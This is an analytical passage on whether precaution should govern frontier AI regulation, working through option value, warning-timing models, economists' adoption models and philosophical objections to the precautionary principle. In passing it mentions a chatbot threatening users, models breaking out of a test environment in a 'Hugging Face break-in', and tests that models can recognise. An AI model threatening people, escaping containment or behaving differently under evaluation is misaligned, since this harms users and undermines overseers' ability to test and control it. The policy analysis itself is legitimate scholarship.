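The tobacco comparison fits only partly. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the companies disputed it. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe, so asking for it was not denial. The comparison fits better when companies withhold what they know. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong.

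Their stronger argument is that evidence of safety can mislead, because a technology that usually works will produce good results until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings before the tenth, in which it broke apart.

Casper and colleagues distinguish restrictions on what developers may do with their systems from procedural rules, such as duties to register models or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the restrictions, but they think it is a reason to adopt the procedural rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. If a procedural rule uses a badly drawn computing-power threshold, a few companies have to file unnecessary paperwork.

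The two camps therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 signatories also wanted incident reports and thought a register of capable models might help, though they did not say that governments should make either compulsory. Both camps accept that thin evidence can justify postponing the most burdensome restrictions, but they disagree about how long it is safe to wait.

### Option value

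Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley, and the dam would be worth 110. Left alone, the valley is worth either 200 or nothing, with even chances, depending on whether its plants turn out to be useful in medicine. On average the valley is worth 100, so a government that compared the averages would build. But suppose it can learn the answer by waiting a year, at a cost of 5 in lost electricity. If the plants are useful, it keeps the valley and has 200. If they are useless, it builds the dam a year late and has 105. The average result of waiting is

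0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 105 = 152.5,

which is 42.5 better than building at once. The gain exists only because the year brings information and because nobody can put the valley back.

Option value favours whichever course is easier to reverse, and in AI policy people disagree about which that is. Some worry that laws are hard to repeal. A licensing system creates an agency with a budget and companies that have paid to comply, some of which will want to keep newcomers out. All of them have reasons to resist repeal, so on this view it is better to learn first and legislate afterwards. Others worry more about being unable to undo the effects of the technology. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies. Schools and hospitals that have reorganised their work around a system can't easily drop it, and human extinction would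 be permanent.

Acting too early and acting too late are both partly irreversible mistakes, so a government has to compare them case by case. Legislatures sometimes repeal bad laws, and the usual loss is some years of forgone benefits. When the risk is extinction, the comparison clearly favours acting early. It is much closer for ordinary cyberattacks, since companies can restore most damaged systems within weeks, and a clumsy law might well be harder to undo than the damage.

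The prospect of learning more can be a reason for a government to do more now, to keep its choices open, but Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found in 2000 that this is true only under certain conditions. In their model, people use a product that may be toxic, and the harm depends on their total use over two periods. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic it is. Knowing they can adjust later encourages people to use more now, but worrying that the news will be bad encourages them to use less now, to leave themselves room.

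Which effect wins depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *A* be their risk aversion, which measures how much they dislike a gamble, and *P* their prudence, which measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. For a broad family of preferences, expected learning justifies stronger early action only if *P* > 2*A*. In the version economists use most, with consumption *c* and a single coefficient *γ*,

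*A* = *γ*/*c* and *P* = (*γ* + 1)/*c*,

so the condition becomes *γ* < 1. Economists usually assume that *γ* is 1 or more. On that assumption, expecting to learn is, if anything, a reason to do less now. If people cannot take back what they have already used, the option-value argument pushes the other way again. So the fact that scientists will know more in two years does not settle anything until someone says what would become irreversible in those two years.

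### A simple model of waiting

A government deciding whether to adopt safeguards now or wait for a warning needs five numbers: the chance *p* that the danger is real, the chance *q* that a clear warning comes in time if the danger is real, the damage *D*, the cost *C*₁ of adopting safeguards now, and the cost *C*₂ of adopting them later in a hurry.

If the government acts now, it pays *C*₁ whatever the truth. If it waits and the danger is not real, it pays nothing. If the danger is real, it pays *C*₂ when the warning comes in time and suffers *D* when it doesn't. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average if

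*C*₁ < *p*[*qC*₂ + (1 − *q*)*D*].

Take *p* = 0.02, *D* = 1000, *C*₁ = 5 and *C*₂ = 20. With an even chance of a timely warning, waiting costs

0.02 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1000) = 10.2,

about twice the price of acting now. If the chance of a warning is 95 per cent, waiting costs 1.38, and acting now would waste money. Almost all of the 10.2 comes from the possibility of a missed warning. The higher price of late safeguards accounts for only 0.2 of it.

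The two courses cost the same when

*q* = (*D* − *C*₁/*p*)/(*D* − *C*₂),

which is about 0.77 here. A government that is more than 77 per cent confident of a timely warning should wait. The required confidence rises quickly with *p*:

| Chance that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a timely warning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent or less | Any value |
| 1 per cent | 0.51 |
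| 2 per cent | 0.77 |
| 5 per cent | 0.92 |
| 16 per cent | 0.99 |

The costs are invented, so the thresholds are only illustrative, but they show why people who read the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. The forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 0.35 per cent. With these costs, someone who accepts that estimate should wait even if no warning would ever come. Someone who accepts the 5 per cent median from the large survey of AI researchers should wait only if a timely warning is nearly certain.

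Supporters of evidence-first policy in effect claim that *q* is high, or that better monitoring can raise it. The record is mixed. The Hugging Face break-in was an early warning that did limited damage, but tests that models can recognise may keep giving reassuring results for too long. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. If the chance of a clear warning is 0.9 and the chance that a government then acts in time is 0.8, *q* is only 0.72, which is below the break-even point. Even 0.8 may be too high, since laws usually take years.

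### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that safeguards work completely. If they prevent only half the damage, whether a government adopts them early or late, acting now costs 5 plus the remaining expected damage of 10, and the break-even *q* falls from 0.77 to about 0.52. Waiting looks better because early safeguards prevent less damage. If safeguards would stop half the damage today but research during the delay would raise that to 90 per cent, the break-even falls further, to about 0.28.

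A government need not choose between the two, however. It can adopt the weak safeguard now and the better one when a warning comes. The weak one then earns its cost only in the case where no warning arrives, so it is worth adding if

*C*₁ < *p*(1 − *q*)*eD*,

where *e* is the share of the damage it prevents. With *e* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5, the right-hand side is exactly 5, so the safeguard just breaks even.

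The formula also leaves out any other gain from waiting. Early rules may slow useful products, or impose a bad design that the government would have avoided by waiting a year. If those losses come to 6, acting now costs 11, and waiting costs slightly less even when *q* is only 0.5. This is the strongest part of Newsom's objection, since a rule aimed at the wrong models causes these losses and may prevent little damage.

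The option to repeal a rule strengthens the case for acting early. If the government can recover 3 of the 5 once it learns that the danger was not real, acting early costs about 2.06 on average, and the break-even *q* rises to 0.92. A rule that is easy to withdraw is therefore worth adopting on much weaker evidence than a permanent one.

False alarms also raise the cost of waiting. The calculation so far assumes that a warning comes only when the danger is real. If a harmless technology would also set off an alarm one time in five, a government that waits will sometimes pay 20 unnecessarily, which adds about 3.9 to the average cost. Even with *q* at 0.95, waiting then costs about 5.3, slightly more than acting now.

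Finally, somebody has to estimate *p*. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues that governments needn't wait until they can calculate it. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he recommends a strategy called maximin for technologies that pose a non-trivial but unquantified risk of catastrophe. Under maximin, the government picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This makes *q* irrelevant, because the worst outcome of waiting is always a missed warning, however unlikely.

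Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the chances that AI surpasses human abilities, that its goals conflict with ours, and that humanity then dies out. This is better than guessing the chance of extinction directly, but there are only loose precedents for each part, such as the species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27, nearly enough to move *p* from the top of the table to the bottom.

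### What the economists' models show

Most economic models of AI risk are about how fast to adopt the technology, so "waiting" in them means delaying the adoption of AI, whereas in a debate about safeguards it means delaying the rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. People learn whether a disaster is coming only as time passes. After *t* years without one, the odds that it is coming are multiplied by e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming.

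Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster and, if one is coming, an average wait of 20 years. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first, so adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

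A better technology would spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more harm when it goes wrong, and a few years' delay loses little of the total value of future output when output is growing so fast. This result holds only if the damage is large enough to outweigh the technology's benefits. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

In this model, private companies adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that differ by sector would correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each sector to set them. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and let companies in other sectors choose freely.

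Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. One is that a year without disaster is equally reassuring however little the technology is used. Another is that society can choose whether to use AI but cannot make it safer. They acknowledge that if rules could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. Ten safe years with one machine are good evidence about that machine, though not a guarantee, since Challenger was lost on its tenth flight after nine successful ones. But frontier AI changes every few months, so a safe year with last year's model may show little about the next one.

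Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, accepts the general approach but assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, so wider use makes them more likely to discover an existing harm. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that people value the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. With learning and the ability to reverse, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because the planner can stop after one bad period and keep the benefits otherwise.

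The results change when adoption is irreversible, or when people can learn from laboratory tests. Gans compares each case with a world in which nobody learns anything. Here, an optimist is a planner who expects the benefits to outweigh the damage on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if they can reverse it | Effect if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
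| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster or unchanged for a pessimist |
| From laboratory tests | None | Slower for an optimist; none for a pessimist |

So the economists' disagreement is largely about facts. Gans's account seems right for a new tutoring program, because no laboratory test will show how students' habits change over five years, and a school can usually withdraw the program. It fits catastrophic dangers poorly, because if the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, people will learn of the danger from wider use too late. Gans mostly considers ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and treats catastrophic risk as a matter for other kinds of AI. Learning in the laboratory also carries risks, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test.

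### The price of delay

Holding back AI also means holding back whatever good it would do. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs those gains against extinction. Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a constant annual risk of killing everyone. It is then worth running AI for another year as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* the annual risk and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today. As people grow richer an extra year of life becomes worth more to them, so *v* rises until the risk is no longer worth taking.

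The answers depend heavily on *γ*, the same coefficient of risk aversion as before, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With *γ* = 1 and an annual risk of 1 per cent, it is best to run AI for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, it is best to stop at once for either value of *γ*. Jones says that the risk figures are made up.

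Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than extra wealth does. In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. With *γ* = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life are measured in the same units as the lives at risk. A forum post that extends the model, *'The AI Dilemma'*, finds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy would also grow without advanced AI.

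The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for both speed and delay, depending on whose lives count. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that each moment's delay in developing advanced technology prevents a vast number of possible future lives. But extinction would prevent all of them, so lowering its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

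In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from 2026, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. They have perhaps 40 years left on average. If an AI far more capable than people could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, they might live about 1,400 years. They would then gain on average from any gamble with a chance of death below

1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97 per cent.

People alive today need not gamble on advanced AI now, because the odds may improve. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year, so on this view another year of safety work is worth the wait only if it lowers the risk by about that much. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. The calculation depends on AI nearly abolishing ageing, which nobody can promise. It also lets present people stake the existence of everyone who would come after them, and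 many would reject it for that reason alone.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) has since estimated how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that developers will build it anyway. American agencies value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, more than a year's output per head. Jones assumes that the chance of extinction within ten years is 1 per cent, that spending could remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special weight on the distant future, supports much more spending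 on preventing catastrophes.

Such a large figure is open to doubt, and Jones varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in about a third, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones would not name an exact figure.

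The estimate depends most on whether spending can improve safety at all, which is its least certain input. It also cannot show whether governments should start now or in three years, because nobody in the model learns anything before the risk arrives.

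## Can the rule be defended as a general principle?

The economists' models require a probability of disaster, and nobody has a reliable one for frontier AI. Supporters of precaution offer it as a guide for that situation. Critics reply that it gives no guidance, because safeguards can also do harm, and a government that tries to avoid every possible harm will find a reason to reject each of its options.

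### Sunstein's objection

The American law professor Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), attacks strict precaution, under which a government must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The argument has three steps:

1. Strict precaution forbids any step that might do serious harm.
2. Every step might do serious harm, including regulating and doing nothing.
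3. So strict precaution forbids every step.

A country that closes its nuclear plants for fear of an accident, for example, will probably burn more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein had already concluded in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strict principle fails because it "leads in no direction at all".

The argument applies easily to AI. A government that slows frontier models may also delay the medicines they would help discover. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, mentions vaccine development and protein structure prediction, and concludes that nobody can yet judge whether it would be worse to suffer AI's harms or to lose its benefits.

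Safeguards may also hand the lead to a less careful developer. Suppose a careful developer would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it built a very powerful system first, and a careless rival would have a 3 per cent chance. The rival has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so the total risk is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 per cent.

Now suppose a safeguard halves the careful developer's risk but slows that developer down. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 30 per cent, the total risk falls to 1.25 per cent and the safeguard is worth having. If the rival's chance rises to 40 per cent, the total risk rises to 1.5 per cent and the safeguard makes everyone slightly less safe.

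Sunstein thinks strict precaution seems to give clear advice only because people look at one danger and overlook the others. People also tend to feel losses more keenly than missed gains, so they notice the harm a new technology does more readily than the benefits that regulation prevents. For example, nobody can identify the patients who died because a company never developed a drug.

None of this applies directly to Principle 15, which only rules out one excuse for delay. Sunstein (2010), in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, objects instead that weak rules of this kind are truisms, useful only against public confusion or interest groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the two complaints together the dilemma objection. Critics say that weak precaution is trivial and strong precaution is incoherent, so no version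 is worth having.

The charge of triviality is easier to answer. If everyone already followed the weak rule, regulators would not have waited so long over asbestos. Steel also argues that the rule restricts how governments may decide, since it excludes any method that cannot reach a decision without probabilities. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is such a method, so a ministry that approves safeguards only after calculating *p* breaks the rule whenever nobody can calculate *p*. But the restriction is fairly loose. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, it leaves every other reason for inaction open.

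Some answers to the charge of incoherence don't work. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it addresses. Surgeons give patients antibiotics to prevent infection, and on this view the practice is precautionary even if it also breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nobody has a good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect. Others say that governments have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to do good, so forgone benefits count for less. But regulating is also an act, and a government that banned a useful system would cause the loss of its benefits.

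A better answer to the second step of Sunstein's argument is that every option carries some risk, but the risks are rarely equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Alan Randall makes this point and adds that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. If a rule covers only grave and credible harms, often only one of the options will carry such harms. Whether that is true for frontier AI depends on the safeguard.

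### Rules for catastrophes only

Sunstein does not oppose all precautions. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, regulators might do best to follow maximin, the worst-case rule that Tokson recommends for AI. Sunstein thinks this could help justify aggressive measures against global warming. Human extinction through AI appears to be a catastrophic risk without assignable probabilities.

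Maximin has a serious weakness when the safeguard itself might fail. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, others think the lake would recover by itself, and others think it will die in any case. The treatment would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores this harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12.

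| | The treatment works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result of treating the lake is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, recommends the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in the same situation. The maximum regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule recommends treatment. Some writers have proposed maximin as the correct reading of precaution, and others have proposed minimax regret.

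Most AI safeguards resemble the lake treatment, because nobody knows whether they work. If a safeguard costs money and the disaster could happen anyway, its worst case is the disaster plus the cost, so maximin counts against it. If the disaster is extinction, the lost money makes almost no difference, so the worst cases are about equally bad and maximin doesn't favor either choice. Tokson's argument and the Anti-Catastrophe Principle therefore work only for safeguards that would prevent the catastrophe, or that people can reasonably expect to prevent it.

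The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin more carefully. His core precautionary principle, published in 2006, takes its conditions from John Rawls, the political philosopher. It applies when

1. people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes; and
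4. those outcomes are realistic.

Buying home insurance is an everyday case, since the premium is a small loss and an uninsured fire could ruin a family. Gardiner (2004) argued that climate change meets conditions of this kind, partly because stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world output. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that a permanent loss of 2 per cent would delay the doubling of American incomes from 2060 to 2062.

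### Does frontier AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The first condition is easy to meet, because experts put the chance of extinction anywhere from zero to 70 per cent and have no accepted method for determining whose estimate is closest. Extinction also easily meets the third condition, though a cyberattack whose damage people could repair meets it less easily. The fourth condition holds for biological misuse and temporary loss of control, but it is doubtful for extinction because nobody has observed the later steps that would lead to it.

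Whether the second condition holds depends on the safeguard. A developer that isolates its models properly during tests, or reports its accidents, gives up very little, and so does everyone else. Schelling's comparison would exaggerate the sacrifice required of such safeguards.

A long halt is very different. Suppose that AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, as Jones assumes in some calculations. After ten years people would be about 2.6 times as rich as now, compared with 1.2 times without it, so a ten-year halt would leave them with less than half the income they could have had. The medical losses could be worse. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI prevented even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. Hardly anyone would say that they care little about that. These figures may be far too high, but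 a government that doesn't know whether they are can't claim that the second condition is met.

Defenders of a halt could adopt the economist Jonathan Aldred's stricter reading of the condition. On this reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, so people should accept a modest result to be sure of avoiding them. Extinction is the obvious example. But a halt might not rule out extinction, because a rival could continue in secret or humanity might need advanced AI to survive an engineered pandemic. If extinction is possible with or without a halt, the argument no longer favours halting.

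Gardiner's principle therefore supports cheap safeguards that are likely to work. Steel objects that these cases are too easy, since almost any sensible rule recommends a cheap and effective protection against catastrophe. That is true, but governments don't always do what is easy and sensible, and much of the argument in AI policy is about cheap measures such as incident reports. Gardiner's principle still helps little with expensive ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and offers a handful of practices from navigation in place of a single rule.

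Greg Bognar, another philosopher, objects that the principle is redundant. People who don't know the probabilities can treat all the outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the best average outcome, which gives the same answer in Gardiner's cases. For AI, this method would give a 50 per cent chance of extinction if one lists two outcomes, survival and extinction, and 33 per cent if one adds a third. Hansson calls this reasoning the tuxedo fallacy, because it treats the unknown like a casino, where the odds are fixed.

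If researchers one day produce good probabilities, the first condition will no longer hold, but the case for precaution might survive. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from risk-avoidance, the view that people should give more weight to the worse outcomes even when they know the odds. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. On that view, a government could reasonably spend more on preventing a catastrophe than the average loss would justify, but how much more would depend on its attitude to risk.

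### Steel's consistency test

Steel tries to cover the harder cases as well. The usual way to avoid paralysis is to set a fixed threshold of evidence and ignore any danger that falls below it. Steel points out that this fails whenever the harm from the safeguard also passes the threshold, because the rule then recommends both adopting and rejecting the same measure.

Steel's solution is to require that a safeguard be proportional to the threat, meaning consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a safeguard must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheapest safeguard that passes this test. Steel says precaution could not justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq if no version of the principle consistently recommended it. An invasion can cause the kind of mass death it is meant to prevent.

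In practice, someone applying the rule first chooses a level of safety, then finds the weakest standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't forbid its own remedy. Suppose the aim is to avoid AI accidents that kill thousands of people. A rule against any policy that could possibly lead to such an accident is too broad, because even careful isolation of test models might lead to one, perhaps by keeping out a researcher who would have spotted a fatal flaw. So the standard has to rise, say to harms supported by experiments or real incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, the danger from badly isolated models meets that standard, but the imagined danger from isolating them doesn't. The rule then recommends isolation, and efficiency means choosing the cheapest kind that works.

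A halt by one country is harder to defend. Rival developers compete hard, so the evidence that a careless one would take the lead is about as good as the evidence for the danger the halt is meant to prevent. The same version of the principle therefore counts against the halt. A halt observed by all the leading countries would avoid this problem but would still lose the medical benefits.

The test can still be manipulated, because its result depends on which aim is chosen at the start. The comparison counts the lives that AI might have saved if the aim is to prevent avoidable deaths of any kind, but not if the aim is to prevent deaths from AI. Steel's method can show that a policy contradicts its stated aim, but people still have to argue about what the aim should be. The broader aim seems fairer, since a death for want of a drug matters as much as a death in an accident.

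### Imaginary catastrophes

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a related worry about what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution. Turner and Hartzell compare this principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the mere possibility of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would lose by believing. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe out of prudence. Similarly, any precaution could conceivably lead to a catastrophe of its own.

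The requirement that measures be cost-effective doesn't remove the problem. Take the 10 million dollars that American agencies assign to a life, and apply it to 8 billion people. If somebody imagines a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the average loss is

0.000001 × 8 billion × 10 million = 80 billion dollars,

and a measure that removed the danger would be worth any smaller sum. A person who imagined a thousand such dangers could justify spending 80 trillion dollars, which is most of a year's world output.

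An evidence trigger would exclude most of these cases, including the vengeful god and the thousand invented disasters, because it requires observations that support a danger before anyone weighs the harm it could do. It would not exclude biological misuse, since people have made biological weapons and models give expert-level laboratory advice.

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can set the trigger well. If it is too low, every risky activity qualifies, and if it is too high, the rule no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where it was wanted. They conclude that making the principle more precise makes it less plausible. That seems too pessimistic. The Seabed Disputes Chamber and the EU's courts have for years used triggers between these extremes without setting a numerical threshold or stopping all industry, although the results were not always easy to predict.

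The trigger still doesn't limit how much a government should spend on a danger that meets it. Money spent on preventing loss of control is not available for pandemics, so officials applying the Principle 15 rule also have to compare the costs and benefits of different safeguards, even if the numbers are rough.

### False alarms and missed warnings

If precaution often led governments to make mistakes, that would be a practical argument against it, whatever its philosophical merits. The European Environment Agency has looked for such mistakes twice. Its *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors of the 2001 collection asked each case study's author the same broad questions, beginning with when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did. The agency concluded that regulators had clearly ignored many early warnings and some "loud and late" ones. A British factory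 inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kinds of asbestos until a century later.

Critics could say that the editors had picked cases of delay and so found delay. The second volume, in 2013, therefore included a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner on false alarms, meaning cases where a government regulated as a precaution and later turned out not to have needed to. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples and, according to the European Environment Agency, confirmed only four:

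- the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came;
- American restrictions on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly suspected of causing cancer in people;
- the reluctance of American authorities to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food;
- the extra maize that American farmers planted in 1971 because they expected a leaf disease to return.

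*Categorizing mistaken false positives*, an earlier study of the same question, explains why the other cases did not qualify as false alarms. In some, the danger was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or nobody had regulated at all. Others were trade-offs between two risks. Nitrates in cured meat, for example, can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a deadly food poisoning, and officials decided not to ban them, according to Dialogue Earth. The earlier study concluded that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against using precaution in future.

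That conclusion is too strong. A critic writing for Cambridge Network, a British business network, objects that the classification rested on the researchers' own judgement of how confident they were, and that a campaign that led to no regulation did not count as a false alarm, however much fear it spread. The sample also consists of products that somebody complained about, so it misses inventions that companies abandoned early because of the rules, which the researchers could hardly have found. And if a government bans a substance while the evidence is unsettled, scientists may lose interest in it, so the case is never settled and never counted as a false alarm.

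The study found that four of 88 complaints about unnecessary precaution held up, but it did not measure the share of all precautionary rules that were unnecessary. It does show that many of the stories told against precaution are wrong. Together with the asbestos record, that is decent evidence that regulators have often erred by acting late, at least with chemicals. Frontier AI differs because its products change within months, whereas asbestos stayed the same for a century.

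The best evidence that precaution can cause deaths comes from Japan. Within 14 months of the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, all of Japan's reactors had stopped. Power companies replaced them with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent, with much larger increases in regions that had relied on nuclear power than in those that had not. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used these regional differences to study the effects, and found that households cut their electricity use, especially in winter, and more people died in very cold weather.

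| Cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Dearer electricity, 21 largest cities, 2011–14 | At least 1,280 |
| Evacuation after the accident | 1,232 |
| Radiation, directly attributed by 2019 | None |
| Radiation, projected in total | 130 |

The cities studied have 28 per cent of Japan's population. If higher electricity prices raised mortality at the same rate in the rest of the country, they caused about 4,600 deaths in four years. The Fukushima accident's toll is below 1,400, including projected deaths from radiation. Neidell and colleagues conclude that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

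This comparison is slightly off the point, because closing reactors in 2012 could prevent later accidents but could not undo the one in 2011. On the same figures, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents on the scale of Fukushima in four years to save lives overall, and it is hard to believe they did. The calculation leaves out abandoned land and nuclear waste, but also the air pollution from the fossil fuels. Most of the deaths from the accident also came from a precaution, the evacuation, although more people would presumably have died of radiation if everybody had stayed.

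Neidell and colleagues define the precautionary principle as a ban on activities whose dangers people do not fully understand, and cite Principle 15 as an example. Their definition fits the World Charter for Nature much better. Under Principle 15, Japan would have had to consider whether closing its nuclear plants was cost-effective, and with the cold-weather deaths included it probably was not. The Japanese government also took away a source of power that people already relied on. Stopping the training of a future model takes nothing away from present users, though they may miss out on later benefits. Switching off a system on which hospitals already depended could cause harm much as the closures did in Japan, so it is usually safer to add a safeguard before people come to rely on a system.

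### Innovation first

Some critics start from the opposite presumption. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue for what they call the innovation principle. It holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should help them spread and build guardrails where necessary. They say precaution would make AI slower to develop, more expensive and worse, and that countries that practise it would lose ground to China.

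The general presumption is reasonable, since most new software harms nobody, but it gives a government little guidance on an innovation for which there is credible evidence of catastrophic risk. People learn from trial and error only if they survive the errors. Castro and McLaughlin also define precaution as a duty on developers to prove safety, which Principle 15 does not impose, and they call for guardrails "where necessary" without saying how sure one must be that they are necessary. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible and uses the combination to support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under official supervision. Sandboxes suit a new medical chatbot much better than a model that breaks out of its test environment.

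Bronwyn Howell makes a narrower case in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024). Howell argues that precautionary risk rules were made for older kinds of AI and do not suit models such as ChatGPT, so governments should regulate particular applications case by case. This approach works for a model that gives legal advice or marks exams, but it would have missed the Hugging Face incident, because the models that caused it were still being tested and had no application.

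The law professor John McGinnis is more worried about who builds advanced AI. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that governments should support the development of friendly AI instead of trying to prohibit dangerous AI. He reasoned that other countries would ignore a ban and that the best protection against a hostile system is a friendly one that arrives first.

This is a good argument against a halt by one country, as Steel's test also suggests. It is a much weaker argument against safeguards that take little time. In the earlier example, the safeguard is worth adopting as long as the rival's chance of winning stays below 36 per cent. McGinnis's reasoning also assumes that the friendly developer can control what it builds. If it can't, winning the race doesn't help, and if someone steals the model, the careless rival gets it anyway. Since every competitor can reason the same way about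 the others, all of them could end up dropping safeguards that each would have preferred to keep.

### Resilience instead of precaution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject extinction estimates as a guide to policy, also offer an alternative to precaution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but took decades to do so. Their case for resilience runs roughly as follows:

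1. Organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so societies have time to adjust.
2. Nobody can predict which harms will matter most.
3. Stronger general defences help against many harms, whichever of them occur.
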